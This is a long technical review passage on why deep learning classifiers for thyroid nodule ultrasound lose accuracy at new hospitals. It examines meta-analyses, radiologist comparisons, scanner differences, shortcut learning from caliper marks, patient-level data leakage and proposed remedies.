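Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, examined 86 diagnostic algorithms. Performance fell in 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 in 21 (24%). They found no study feature associated with the size of the fall. If that is right, a hospital can't tell from a paper's description which network will stay accurate. However, the studies differed so much in disease, type of scan and performance measure that Yu and colleagues could easily have missed a real association.

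An average fall of 0.06 would be tolerable for many purposes, but the next network could lose much more accuracy. The nine thyroid AUC pairs come from only five networks, and the average fall is 0.05 when each network counts once. A rough prediction interval for a sixth network runs from no loss to a loss of nearly 0.3. Five networks are too few to narrow that interval, and one of them is the TN5000 ensemble, whose test images the researchers prepared differently from the training images.

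Part of the fall may also come from how researchers choose algorithms, rather than from the new hospital. They often try several and publish the one with the best internal score, which is usually partly due to luck. When Ni and colleagues kept only the most accurate algorithm from each study, pooled sensitivity rose from 91% to 93% and specificity from 89% to 90%. An algorithm chosen this way would tend to do slightly worse on new patients, even at its own hospital.

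### Results that never reach a meta-analysis

Researchers may be less likely to publish a network that failed. All three meta-analyses checked for this with Deeks' test, which tests whether a study's accuracy is related to its size. Small studies with poor results are the easiest to leave unpublished, so if the published small studies report better accuracy than the large ones, some small studies with poor results are probably missing. None of the three found a significant link (p = 0.51 for Gatta and colleagues, 0.28 for Zhan and colleagues and 0.50 for Ni and colleagues).

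Zhan and colleagues conclude from Deeks' test and a second test that publication bias was absent, which is too strong. Deeks' test can't detect poor results that large and small groups are equally likely to withhold, and it often misses a real difference between small and large studies when studies vary as much as these do.

It is also poorly suited to the kind of selection that matters most here. A team whose network does badly at a second hospital can publish only the internal result, and readers will not know that anything is missing. Most of the 184 papers that Gatta and colleagues rejected reported no external test, and readers cannot tell how many of those teams had run one. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias in radiology generally, because so many published networks did well on both internal and external tests. The true average fall is therefore probably larger than 6%,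 by an unknown amount.

Better results at a second hospital also call for caution. Yu and colleagues warn that test data may have leaked into training or that the outside patients may be unrepresentative. Such gains also occur outside thyroid imaging. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, as well as a speech classifier whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

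Incomplete reporting also removes studies from the meta-analyses. Nine of the 27 papers that Gatta and colleagues accepted did not give all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), and Zhan and colleagues dropped 97 of the 192 papers they read in full because of incomplete data. If teams with good results reported them more fully than other teams did, the pooled averages would be too high.

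### Flaws in the studies that were pooled

All three groups rated their studies with QUADAS-2 or a version of it adapted to AI. The checklist covers how researchers chose patients, ran the test and established the true diagnosis, and whether every patient went through the same steps. Ni and colleagues rated 27 diagnostic studies. The risk of bias was high or unclear for the choice of patients in 9 studies and for the steps patients went through in 11. In 6, it was high or unclear because the researchers had not set a threshold in advance.

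Gatta and colleagues found the same fault in several of their external tests, where it was unclear from the papers whether the threshold was chosen before or after the results were known. A threshold chosen afterwards can hide the kind of failure that an external test should reveal.

Zhan and colleagues judged 11 of their 28 studies biased in their choice of patients because they included only people who had surgery. They still call the quality of the evidence satisfactory and the findings "highly reliable". In all three main estimates, a study with a poor rating counted as much as a good one of the same size.

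Some of these faults bias the results in a predictable direction. In *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of 49 studies of nodules with indeterminate biopsies, the most common problem was that only patients who had surgery received a confirmed diagnosis. Such studies, like a hospital's own archive, leave out many of the cancers that looked harmless. If the studies behind the pooled sensitivity of 87% had the same problem, the true sensitivity is probably lower.

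## Whether the fall comes from the network or from harder cases

A network's AUC can fall at a new hospital because the images differ from those it was trained on, or because that hospital's nodules are harder for anyone to classify as benign or malignant. Training on local images may fix the first problem, but it can do little to help identify a cancer that looks exactly like a benign nodule.

In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated patients whose risk depended on one measurement and built a model with an AUC of 0.92. When they tested it on new patients who were more alike, the AUC fell to 0.88, although the measurement predicted the outcome as well as before. In another simulation, the measurement had become less predictive but the patients varied more, and the AUC stayed at 0.92.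 The model had still failed, because a correct model would have reached 0.96.

Researchers can separate the two causes by simulation. They draw an outcome at random for each new patient according to the model's predicted risk, then calculate the AUC against these simulated outcomes. This gives the AUC the model would reach in those patients if its predictions were correct. Nieboer and colleagues applied this benchmark to a model that predicts death after brain injury, which had an AUC of 0.71 in the patients used to build it. In one outside group the AUC was 0.68 and the benchmark 0.69, so differences in the patients explained most of the fall. In another the AUC was 0.64 and the benchmark 0.70, so most of the fall came from the model. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) extends the idea from the AUC to the whole curve.

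The benchmark uses the spread of the model's own predictions to estimate how varied the patients are, which makes it less useful for a network that reads images. If a blurry scanner pushed every score towards the middle, the benchmark would fall too, and the network's failure would look like the effect of testing it on very similar nodules.

### Radiologists as a control

Radiologists who read the same images offer a check that does not depend on the network's scores. If the nodules are harder at the second hospital, the radiologists should do worse there as well. The comparison is a difference of differences:

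relative change = (network's AUC elsewhere − network's AUC at home) − (readers' AUC elsewhere − readers' AUC at home)

Suppose a network falls from 0.95 to 0.85 while radiologists fall from 0.90 to 0.84. Harder cases would then explain 0.06 of the network's 0.10 loss, leaving a relative change of −0.04 due to the network itself. In Li and colleagues' study, the same calculation for sensitivity gives the Tianjin network an extra loss of about 5 percentage points in Jilin and 1 in Weihai.

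Few studies allow the calculation. In *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, Gatta and colleagues count three direct comparisons with radiologists among 27 studies with external data. Their list includes at least two more, both Korean, but such comparisons are still rare. Gui and colleagues had six radiologists read images from all four of their hospitals but pooled the results, so it is unclear whether the radiologists also did worse outside Chongqing.

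### The Duke retest

Buda, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues (2019) trained a small convolutional network on 1,278 nodules from one hospital, about 127 of them malignant, in *Management of Thyroid Nodules Seen on US Images*. Their software finds the calipers, the marks a sonographer places around a nodule to measure it, and crops two views of the nodule for the network. They also trained the network to predict the features that radiologists grade. Buda (2020), in *Deep learning matches performance of radiologists in diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, credits this extra task with helping the network learn general features from a small dataset.

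On 99 further nodules from the same hospital, the network recommended a biopsy for 13 of 15 cancers, the same number as three experts from the committee behind the American TI-RADS. It spared 44 of the 84 benign nodules a biopsy, and the experts spared 43. Yee's *Deep learning comparable to rads for thyroid management* lists an AUC of 0.87 for the network, 0.91 for the experts and an average of 0.82 for nine other radiologists.

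Weng, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues then tested the network on 378 nodules from Duke University, which had supplied none of the training images (*Deep learning for classification of thyroid nodules on ultrasound*, 2023). The network's AUC was only 0.69. Four radiologists with 2 to 22 years' experience rated the same images on a five-point scale, and their AUCs were 0.63 to 0.66.

| AUC | Original hospital, 1,278 training nodules | Original hospital, 99 test nodules | Duke, 378 nodules |
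|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Radiologists, average | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Network's lead | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Radiologists, combined judgement | – | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The network and the average radiologist both scored 0.18 lower at Duke than on the 99 test nodules, so the gap between them did not change. The gap in the bottom row also barely changed, with the network 0.04 behind the expert panel on the test nodules and 0.03 behind the four readers' averaged ratings at Duke. Weng and colleagues conclude that the Duke nodules were harder than average.

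The true fall in the network's AUC was probably smaller than 0.18. The AUC of 0.87 is based on 15 cancers, so its margin of error is about 0.12. The figure of 0.78 presumably comes from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on nine tenths of the nodules and test on the rest. It is based on 127 cancers, which makes it a more precise baseline. From that baseline, the network's AUC fell by 0.09 and the radiologists' by 0.16. Neither baseline suggests that the network's AUC fell more than the radiologists', but an extra fall of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected.

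### Scanners at Duke

About 94% of the original images came from two Siemens models. Three other scanners together supplied 96% of the images at Duke, but about 5% of the original images.

| Scanner | Share of original data | Duke nodules | Network's AUC | Radiologists' average AUC | AUC of radiologists' averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE LOGIQ E9 | 4.0% | 79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
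| Philips iU22 | 0.9% | 218 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Philips ATL HDI 5000 | 0.4% | 64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The network and the radiologists both did best on the scanner that was most common in the network's training data and worst on the rarest. Unfamiliar scanners could explain the network's results, but its training data cannot explain the radiologists'. The network also did not differ significantly from the radiologists' averaged ratings on any of the three scanners, so Weng and colleagues conclude that the change of scanner did not alter its performance relative to readers. They suggest that the HDI 5000's lower resolution may have hampered the radiologists. They also doubt that the calipers, which look different on each make, caused the differences in the network's results, because it did equally well with nodules outlined by hand.

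This reading is reasonable, but 64 nodules are too few to support it firmly. The network scored 0.06 above the average radiologist on the LOGIQ E9 and 0.03 below on the HDI 5000. Its deficit against the averaged ratings grew from 0.04 to 0.08. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.2 on that 0.04 increase, so even a large scanner effect could have gone undetected.

By contrast, a study of younger patients suggests that the fall comes from the network. Yang, Page and colleagues (2023), in *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults*, tested the group's earlier algorithm, apparently the same network, on 139 patients aged 21 or under. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, but its specificity was 36%, down from 52% on the 99 original nodules. Radiologists using TI-RADS averaged 51% specificity, about the same as the nine radiologists in the original test (48%). The network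 had been trained only on adults, and its specificity fell by about 19 points relative to the radiologists'.

### Four hospitals in Korea

In *Diagnosis of thyroid nodules on ultrasonography by a deep convolutional neural network* (2020), Koh, Lee and colleagues trained ten networks on 13,560 images from Severance Hospital in Seoul, tried 1,013 combinations, and kept two single networks and two ensembles. All four had lower AUCs at three other hospitals than at Severance. They then compared the larger ensemble with radiologists on 200 images from each hospital. Two of four thyroid specialists read each set, and none read images from their own hospital.

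| AUC | Severance (home) | Samsung | CHA Bundang | Kyung Hee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| Two radiologists, average | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.870 |
| Ensemble's lead | +0.092 | +0.076 | +0.055 | −0.016 |
| Change in lead | – | −0.016 | −0.037 | −0.108 |
| p-value for the lead | < 0.001 | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.690 |

Across the three outside hospitals, the ensemble's AUC fell by 0.05 on average and the radiologists' AUC did not change, so on these figures harder nodules explain none of the loss.

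The p-values exaggerate the difference between the home hospital and elsewhere. The ensemble's lead over the radiologists was nearly as large at Samsung as at Severance, its home hospital, but the estimate of the radiologists' ability was much less certain. The statistical method treats the two readers as a sample of all radiologists and estimates how much radiologists vary from the gap between them. At Severance the two readers' AUCs happened to be almost identical (0.842 and 0.838), which gave a narrow confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.87. At Samsung they were 0.799 and 0.847, and the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.94. Two readers are too few to make either interval very informative.

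The pairs of readers also differed between hospitals. One radiologist read both the Severance and Samsung images and scored 0.039 lower at Samsung. The ensemble's score fell slightly less, by 0.033, so its relative loss at Samsung disappears when it is compared with that reader alone. Another radiologist read both the Severance and Kyung Hee images and scored 0.055 higher at Kyung Hee, while the ensemble scored 0.078 lower. Compared with that reader alone, the ensemble's relative loss at Kyung Hee is larger. No radiologist read images from both Severance and Bundang.

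The ensemble's results at a fixed cut-off are stronger evidence against it. At a cut-off of 0.6, it wrongly flagged 3 of 34 benign nodules at Severance, 31 of 82 at Bundang and 41 of 102 at Kyung Hee. The radiologists' false-alarm rate changed much less, from 41% at Severance to 44% at Bundang and 34% at Kyung Hee. The ensemble's sensitivity also rose at Bundang and Kyung Hee, so its scores had probably shifted upwards. Koh and colleagues chose the cut-off using the Severance test images, which makes the Severance result look better than it should, but this is unlikely to explain a drop in specificity of about 30 percentage points.

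Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep convolutional neural network for classification of thyroid nodules on ultrasound*, also report that their networks significantly outperformed radiologists only on internal images. On those images, the three networks had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for four radiologists. On 168 images from 59 outside patients, the networks did not significantly outperform the radiologists, although the best network's AUC fell by only 0.03, to 0.83. Unless the radiologists did much better on the outside images, the small sample is probably most of the reason the difference was no longer significant.

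### When readers are a poor control

The method assumes that nodules that are hard for radiologists are equally hard for the network. The Radiological Society of North America article *Deep-Learning Algorithm May Improve Radiologists’ Recommendations for Thyroid Nodule Biopsy* casts doubt on this. In the 2019 test, the network did slightly better than radiologists on nodules that radiologists found difficult, and worse on the easy ones. If Duke differed only in having more difficult nodules, the radiologists' performance should have fallen more than the network's. Equal falls could therefore hide a decline in the network's performance that harder cases don't explain.

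Radiologists' scores also depend on how they grade nodules. Those in the 2019 test used TI-RADS, but most of those at Duke used another set of guidelines and their own judgement, so the change of method may explain part of the fall in their scores. The method can make a large difference. In *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence model for thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy*, Goens, Apey and colleagues (2026) tested a network from Colorado on 101 nodules in Santiago, Chile, counting any indeterminate or worse biopsy result as positive. The same radiologist had a specificity of 40% with the American TI-RADS and 69% with a Chilean system, at nearly the same sensitivity. The network's specificity was 41%, about equal to the radiologist's with the American system and far below it with the Chilean one.

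How well the Duke readers agreed is also uncertain. Weng and colleagues report six kappa values of 0.76 to 0.87, but each matches a whole number of nodules divided by 378, so they are almost certainly simple percentages of agreement, which don't correct for chance.

Wrong labels lower the scores of both the network and the readers, so their effect looks like that of harder cases. At Duke the reference standard was the biopsy result, and "suspicious for malignancy" counted as cancer, although about a quarter of such nodules prove benign. If half of the 147 cancers at Duke were in that category, labelling errors alone would lower an AUC of 0.87 to about 0.82, assuming the errors were unrelated to how the nodules looked. Poor images also lower both scores. A control can show that something hampered both the network and the readers, but not whether the cause was the nodules, the scanner, the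 operator or the labels.

Case selection can also lower the measured accuracy of the test or radiologists that the network is compared with. *Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* compares an adapted version of the Duke network with molecular testing on 47 nodules. The network's AUC was 0.73 and the molecular test's was 0.55. However, 99% of nodules with a positive molecular result had a surgical diagnosis, compared with 19% of those with a negative result, so the comparison left out most nodules that tested negative. Radiologists are at a similar disadvantage when a study includes only nodules that a doctor already found suspicious enough to biopsy.

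All of these readers also worked from still images, and *Real-Time Ultrasonography and the Evaluation of Static Images Yield Different Results*, a study of 842 nodules, found that live scanning and stored images lead to different risk grades. A model's agreement with a radiologist on two stored images is therefore weak evidence that it would agree with the same radiologist during a live scan. Video may not easily solve this, because readers in *Interobserver Agreement in Ultrasound Risk Stratification Systems for Thyroid Nodules* agreed less on video loops than on stills, though experience narrowed the gap.

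### "No significant difference" is not equality

At Duke, the network scored 0.03 below the four radiologists' averaged ratings, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). However, the test may have been too small to detect a real difference. These figures imply a confidence interval from about 0.10 below the radiologists to 0.04 above them, so the network may have been as good as the four readers together or clearly worse.

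Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to show that a network is about as good as radiologists. They decide in advance the largest deficit they would tolerate, called the margin, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Chung, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided diagnosis system for the evaluation of thyroid nodules on ultrasonography*, ran this test on 197 patients with a margin of 10 percentage points. The system classified 88.5% of nodules correctly and passed against less experienced radiologists, who reached 83.0%. It did not pass against a radiologist with seven years' experience, who reached 95.8%, because the measured gap was about 7 points but the confidence interval extended beyond 10.

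A test at Duke with a margin of 0.05 in AUC would have needed about 1,500 nodules, four times as many as Weng and colleagues had. Showing that a network's relative performance stays the same from one hospital to another takes even more nodules, because chance affects the comparison at both hospitals.

### Whether matching the readers is enough

Even if the Duke network matched its readers, both did badly. Assuming again that scores for benign and malignant nodules follow bell curves of equal width, a network with an AUC of 0.69 that caught 90% of cancers would wrongly flag about 72% of benign nodules. The average Duke radiologist, with an AUC of 0.64, would flag about 78% when catching the same share of cancers, so neither would spare many patients a biopsy. A network with an AUC of 0.87 would flag about 38%.

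In Santiago, an endocrinologist using the American TI-RADS had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 19%, both lower than the network's 88% and 41%. A hospital that relies on a similar reader might therefore benefit from the network, even though it performs poorly in absolute terms.

But other remedies may help more. At Duke, averaging four radiologists' ratings gave an AUC of 0.72, higher than the network's, although part of that gain may come from replacing a coarse five-point scale with a finer one. In Santiago, changing the scoring system raised the radiologist's specificity by 29 points. When the images don't contain enough information to tell benign from malignant nodules, a biopsy or a repeat scan helps a patient more than a second reading of the same images by a radiologist or a network.

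## What differs between hospitals in the images themselves

Koh and colleagues' ensemble lost accuracy at three other Korean hospitals, but the radiologists' average accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the images contributed to the ensemble's drop. The same nodule can look different on two scanners, or on one scanner after the operator changes a setting. The stored image may also contain measurement marks and text. Radiologists learn to discount most of these differences, but a network can learn to do so only from its training images.

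### Scanner, probe and settings

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the neck and builds a picture from the echoes. Objects closer together than about one wavelength blur together. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres per second, so the wavelength is 0.31 mm at 5 MHz and 0.13 mm at 12 MHz. Calcium specks that appear as separate dots at 12 MHz may merge into a grey smudge at 5 MHz.

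Higher-frequency ultrasound doesn't reach as deep, because tissue weakens sound by roughly 0.5 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz. At a depth of 3 cm, this makes the returning echo about 30 times weaker at 5 MHz and about 4,000 times weaker at 12 MHz. Operators therefore often use a lower frequency for deep nodules, which gives a less detailed image. In the studies that Zhan and colleagues pooled, the probes' frequency ranges varied from 3–9 MHz to 12–15 MHz.

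Gain controls how much the scanner amplifies the echoes. On a screen that spreads 60 decibels over 255 grey levels, raising the gain by 6 decibels makes pixels about 25 levels brighter. This alone should do little harm, since a filter that detects edges responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. But pixels already nearly white can't get much brighter, so bright specks lose contrast with the tissue around them. Depth determines how much of the neck fits in the picture, so doubling it halves the nodule's width in pixels.

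Scanner manufacturers also differ in how they smooth the grain, sharpen edges and combine echoes from several angles, and they usually don't disclose their methods. Smoothing can erase specks, and sharpening can make a blurred margin look crisp. Radiologists and networks base diagnoses on both specks and margins.

The clearest thyroid experiment on differences between scanners tested outlining nodules, not diagnosing them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Ultrasound Image Segmentation of Thyroid Nodule via Latent Semantic Feature Co-Registration*, trained five networks on 9,000 images from one scanner and tested them on 2,360 other images from that scanner and 800 from a second scanner at the same hospital. They compared the computer's outlines with an expert's using the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores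 1 and no overlap scores 0. The average score fell from 0.91 on the first scanner to 0.73 on the second.

Changing hospitals can't explain that loss, but the first figure may be too high. The researchers split the images from the first scanner at random and don't say whether they kept each patient's images together.

The best-controlled comparison of scanners for diagnosis used CT, X-ray and MRI, not ultrasound. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks on images from different makers' scanners and tested each network on both its own group of images and the other group. Performance was lower on the other group in 10 of 13 comparisons. The average loss in AUC was 0.02 for CT, 0.067 for chest X-rays and 0.097 for MRI, and one prostate network dropped from 0.79 to 0.51. They attribute the small loss in CT to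 its more standardised settings. Some of the losses may also reflect differences between the patients scanned on each make. Ultrasound operators adjust their settings freely, so thyroid networks might lose about as much as MRI networks, but the study did not test this.

Results were more reassuring in *Is the diagnostic model based on convolutional neural network superior*, an ultrasound study of biliary atresia, a blockage of the bile ducts in infants. One network classified 90 to 91% of images correctly on each of the four most common scanners. Another ranged from 87% to 94%, but the differences between scanners were not significant when the researchers counted patients instead of images. The Duke retest also found no clear effect of scanner make on the network's performance relative to radiologists. Scanner differences can seriously harm a network's performance, but the size of their effect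 on thyroid diagnosis is still poorly known.

### What the operator chooses to save

A stored image is one slice through a nodule, and the operator chooses the slice. In a round nodule 15 mm across, a slice 5 mm from the centre shows a circle only about 11 mm across. If the nodule contains a cluster of specks 2 mm wide, only about one in seven parallel slices will cross the cluster, and the specks may be missing from the image the network receives. The angle of the probe also matters, because a nodule can look taller than it is wide, which is a sign of cancer, from one angle but not from another.

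The choice of slice may partly explain why the network's accuracy varied so much between operators in the live-scanning trial. Adjusting a stored image cannot restore a feature that lies outside the slice.

Combining several images of a nodule should help diagnosis. In *ThyroidXL*, Viet, Vu and colleagues describe a public collection of 11,635 images from 4,093 patients at a Vietnamese hospital. They trained seven networks to classify single images, then combined each patient's results in a confidence-weighted vote. On average, this raised sensitivity and specificity by about 2 percentage points each. The gain may have been small because the same physicians had chosen all the images, after screening out blurred ones.

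A video of the whole sweep leaves fewer choices to the operator. Gatta and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.97 for systems that used video or several kinds of ultrasound, the highest in their review. But some of those systems also used information on blood flow and stiffness, so the result can't be attributed to video alone. A more direct test would score every frame of a clip and count how often the diagnosis changes. RSNA's *Thyroid US cine-clip dataset for risk stratification (Stanford, 2017–2018)* (2022) describes clips of biopsied nodules that would suit this test.

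### Cropping, resizing and compression

Many networks depend on a person to mark the nodule. Sherif, Elsayed and Deif (2026), in *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, studied what happens when that mark is wrong or missing. Their network receives the full image and a copy in which everything outside a hand-drawn outline is black. It reached an AUC of 0.993 on 739 ThyroidXL patients. Making the outlines much too large lowered the AUC by only 0.02, but removing them lowered it to 0.64.

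Judging from the average size of the nodules, the enlarged outlines would have had a Dice score of roughly 0.6, close to what automatic outlining achieves at an unfamiliar hospital. In *Multi-Kernel Gated Decoder Adapters* (Sabouri, Bayasi and Rahmim, 2026), a standard convolutional network trained on ThyroidXL had a Dice score of 0.861 on other ThyroidXL patients and 0.590 on DDTI, an older public collection from another centre. Unlike an enlarged outline, which still contains the whole nodule, an automatic outline can miss the nodule entirely. That error is more like the test in which the AUC fell to 0.64.

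Results also depend on whether the nodule is marked with an outline or a box. After further training on TN5000, Sherif and colleagues' network had a specificity of 87% and a sensitivity of 85% with outlines drawn by software, compared with 71% and 90% with simple boxes. The AUCs were 0.914 for outlines and 0.884 for boxes, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the boxes may have shifted the network's scores more than they harmed its ranking of nodules. A hospital that replaces outlines with boxes could still see many more false positives.

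Before an image enters a network, software shrinks it to a fixed size. Chen and colleagues used 128 × 128 pixels, and Sabouri and colleagues 512 × 512. If the picture shows 4 cm of neck, a speck half a millimetre wide covers fewer than two pixels at the smaller size and about six at the larger. Stretching a tight crop to a square removes another clue, because every nodule then appears as tall as it is wide. The TN5000 ensemble was trained on stretched crops, but the TN3K images it was tested on kept the nodules' real proportions.

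Lossy compression discards fine detail to save space. JPEG does this in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which can blur a speck or leave faint edges between blocks. Researchers could easily measure the effect on thyroid diagnosis by compressing the same test images to different degrees. Hospitals can avoid the problem for new images by storing them in a lossless format, as Viet and colleagues did.

### Learning the marks instead of the nodule

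A network that associates cancer with one scanner's darker images has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the diagnosis only at the hospital where the network was trained. Measurement marks can have the same effect, because a sonographer may place calipers mainly on nodules that look suspicious. If marks appear on 80% of a hospital's malignant images and 40% of its benign ones, a network that labels every marked image malignant, and every other image benign, would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 60% and an AUC of 0.70. At a hospital where sonographers measure every nodule, the same network would label every image malignant, and its AUC would be 0.50.

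Stored thyroid images contain many such clues. *Multistep Automated Data Labelling Procedure (MADLaP) for Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound* (2022) describes software that finds calipers and reads the on-screen text, including the side of the neck, the nodule's number and its measurements. In *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Nodules in Thyroid Ultrasound* (2020), researchers used the calipers on 1,278 nodules to generate approximate outlines for training. Calipers therefore show a nodule's location and size, even when they are equally common on benign and malignant nodules.

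Lin and Weng (2024) found that an outlining network trained on ultrasound images with caliper marks failed on images without them. Another, trained on images with the lesion in the centre, failed when the lesion was off-centre. A network trained on neat crops around thyroid nodules could fail in the same way if software places the crop badly.

Caliper marks do not always affect a network's diagnosis. In *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, a study of ovarian tumours, they appeared on about 80% of both benign and malignant images. The network's sensitivity was 88.8% on images with calipers and 89.6% without, and its specificity was 79.1% and 82.4%, respectively. Marks that are equally common in both groups do little to help a network tell benign from malignant tumours. However, the study compared different images, and comparing the same images with and without marks would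 be a stronger test.

Researchers already have pairs of thyroid images saved before and after a sonographer placed the calipers. *Automated Removal of Caliper Annotations from Thyroid Ultrasound Images* describes a network trained on these pairs to remove the marks and fill in the tissue behind them. The researchers judged it on image quality and expert review. Running a diagnostic network on both images of each pair would show directly how much the marks influence its scores.

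Another solution is to leave out marked images, as *A predictive nomogram of thyroid nodules* does. This prevents the network from learning the marks, but the network may then do badly at a clinic whose stored images contain them. Some images in DDTI and TN3K have drawn marks, for example, while ThyroidXL's have none.

A network can also use a nodule's outline as a shortcut. Sherif and colleagues gave one network the hand-drawn outline as an extra input, and its AUC was 0.990, compared with 0.908 for a similar network that received only images. The first network's AUC fell to 0.884 when they supplied mismatched outlines. The gain therefore depended on outlines drawn by experienced radiologists, which most clinics would not have. The drop does not prove that the network relied on something irrelevant, because an outline legitimately shows a nodule's shape.

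Their main network lost only 0.001 when they shuffled outlines among images of the same patient, and they conclude that it is not prone to this shortcut. That conclusion is too strong, because each image still had an outline from a patient with the same diagnosis, and nothing changed for patients with one image. If radiologists had outlined malignant nodules more carefully than benign ones, the network could still have used the difference. Swapping outlines between patients would be a better test.

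The source of an image can by itself suggest the diagnosis. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems* used images from TN5000 and from a second source whose images were all benign. It calculated that a rule calling every TN5000 image malignant and every other image benign would be right 79% of the time. Five of the paper's eleven networks were less accurate than this, and the best reached 83%. This doesn't prove that any network used the source, but reporting accuracy on the TN5000 images alone would have helped to settle the question.

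### One patient in both the training and test sets

A fall in accuracy is the difference between two scores, so an inflated internal score exaggerates it. The usual cause is a random split by image instead of by patient. If each patient has *m* images and a share *t* of all images goes into training, the chance that a test image has a companion from the same patient in the training set is about:

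1 − (1 − *t*)^(*m* − 1)

ThyroidXL has nearly three images per patient on average. If the images were split at random, with 80% used for training, about 96% of test images from patients with three images would have at least one other image of the same patient in the training set. Even if the two images showed different views of the nodule, the network could identify the patient from the texture of the gland or the scanner settings used that day. ThyroidXL's official split avoids this by putting all of a patient's images in the same set.

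Brain-scan research shows how common it can be for images of the same patient to appear in both the training and test sets, and how much this can inflate accuracy. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a public collection of brain-tumour images. Of the 201 test images that researchers could trace to a patient, 192 (95.5%) had another image of the same patient in the training set. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Yağış and colleagues on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease. Splitting the data by image rather than by patient inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets.

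The inflation is probably smaller for thyroid nodules than for brain scans, because two saved views of a nodule can look quite different, whereas neighbouring slices of a brain scan are almost identical. But even modest inflation matters. If a network's true internal AUC is 0.88, leakage raises it to 0.95 and the external AUC is 0.85, the apparent fall is 0.10 and the real one is 0.03. A hospital might then blame its scanner for a fall that is mostly due to leakage.

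### Remedies, measured on unfamiliar images

Sabouri and colleagues tested several remedies for both outlining and diagnosing nodules. They trained all their networks on ThyroidXL, kept patients separate in the internal test, and used DDTI only for testing. Their standard network's AUC fell from 0.931 in the internal test to 0.577 on DDTI, which is close to chance.

That fall is probably larger than the true loss in detecting cancer, because the networks learned to predict whether a radiologist had graded a nodule TI-RADS 4 or 5, not whether it was malignant. ThyroidXL uses the 2017 American system, but DDTI dates from 2015, so its grades must come from a different one. A network's prediction could therefore be correct under one system and wrong under the other.

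The table shows results on unfamiliar images. The score before each change is to the left of the arrow. The first four rows are for tests on DDTI, and the last is for tests on images from the second scanner in the study by Li, Zhu and colleagues.

| Change | Outlining (Dice) | Diagnosis (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter that filters fine detail | 0.590 → 0.659 | 0.577 → 0.642 |
| Second version of the adapter | 0.590 → 0.671 | 0.577 → 0.620 |
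| Reducing conflict between the two tasks | 0.590 → 0.642 | 0.577 → 0.633 |
| MedSAM, pretrained on medical images, instead of the standard network | 0.590 → 0.631 | 0.577 → 0.499 |
| Matching to template nodules, average of five networks | 0.735 → 0.784 | – |

The adapter is a small module added to an outlining network. These networks pass fine detail from their early layers straight to the later ones, and the adapter suppresses detail, such as text or caliper marks, that doesn't fit what the deeper layers have detected. Both versions improved outlining significantly, but the first version's gain in AUC could be due to chance (p = 0.45). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17, so the true effect could be a large gain or a loss.

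Sabouri and colleagues emphasise that the first adapter raised diagnostic accuracy from 41% to 63%, a highly significant gain. However, the highest accuracy in their main comparison, 69%, came from a version of MedSAM with an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. This combination is likely only if one risk group is much larger than the other and the network assigns most images to it. Much of the adapter's gain could therefore come from a shift in its scores, which a local threshold might have achieved more simply.

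Template matching uses what is already known about the shape of nodules. Li, Zhu and colleagues chose nine nodules with expert outlines, trained a network to warp each outline onto the new image, and combined the results with the network's own outline. This recovered about 5 of the 17 or 18 Dice points the networks had lost on the second scanner. *Prior-Guided DETR for Ultrasound Nodule Detection* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses typical widths and proportions to help a network locate nodules. Neither method diagnoses nodules. A better outline may help a later diagnosis, but in Sabouri and colleagues' results the two did not improve together. One variant of the adapter had the highest AUC on DDTI (0.661) but a Dice score of only 0.604.

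**Augmentation** alters training images at random, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness, so that the network learns to ignore such differences. It is easy to apply and can do little harm, but the evidence that it solves this problem is weak. Sabouri and colleagues trained all their networks on images with added noise, blur and distortion, and the networks still did badly on DDTI. Guo, Lu and colleagues found that adding simple noise did not help on another maker's scanner. More elaborate methods mix the brightness and contrast of different images to imitate a change of equipment. Chen and colleagues included one of these, MixStyle, but tested it only within each collection.

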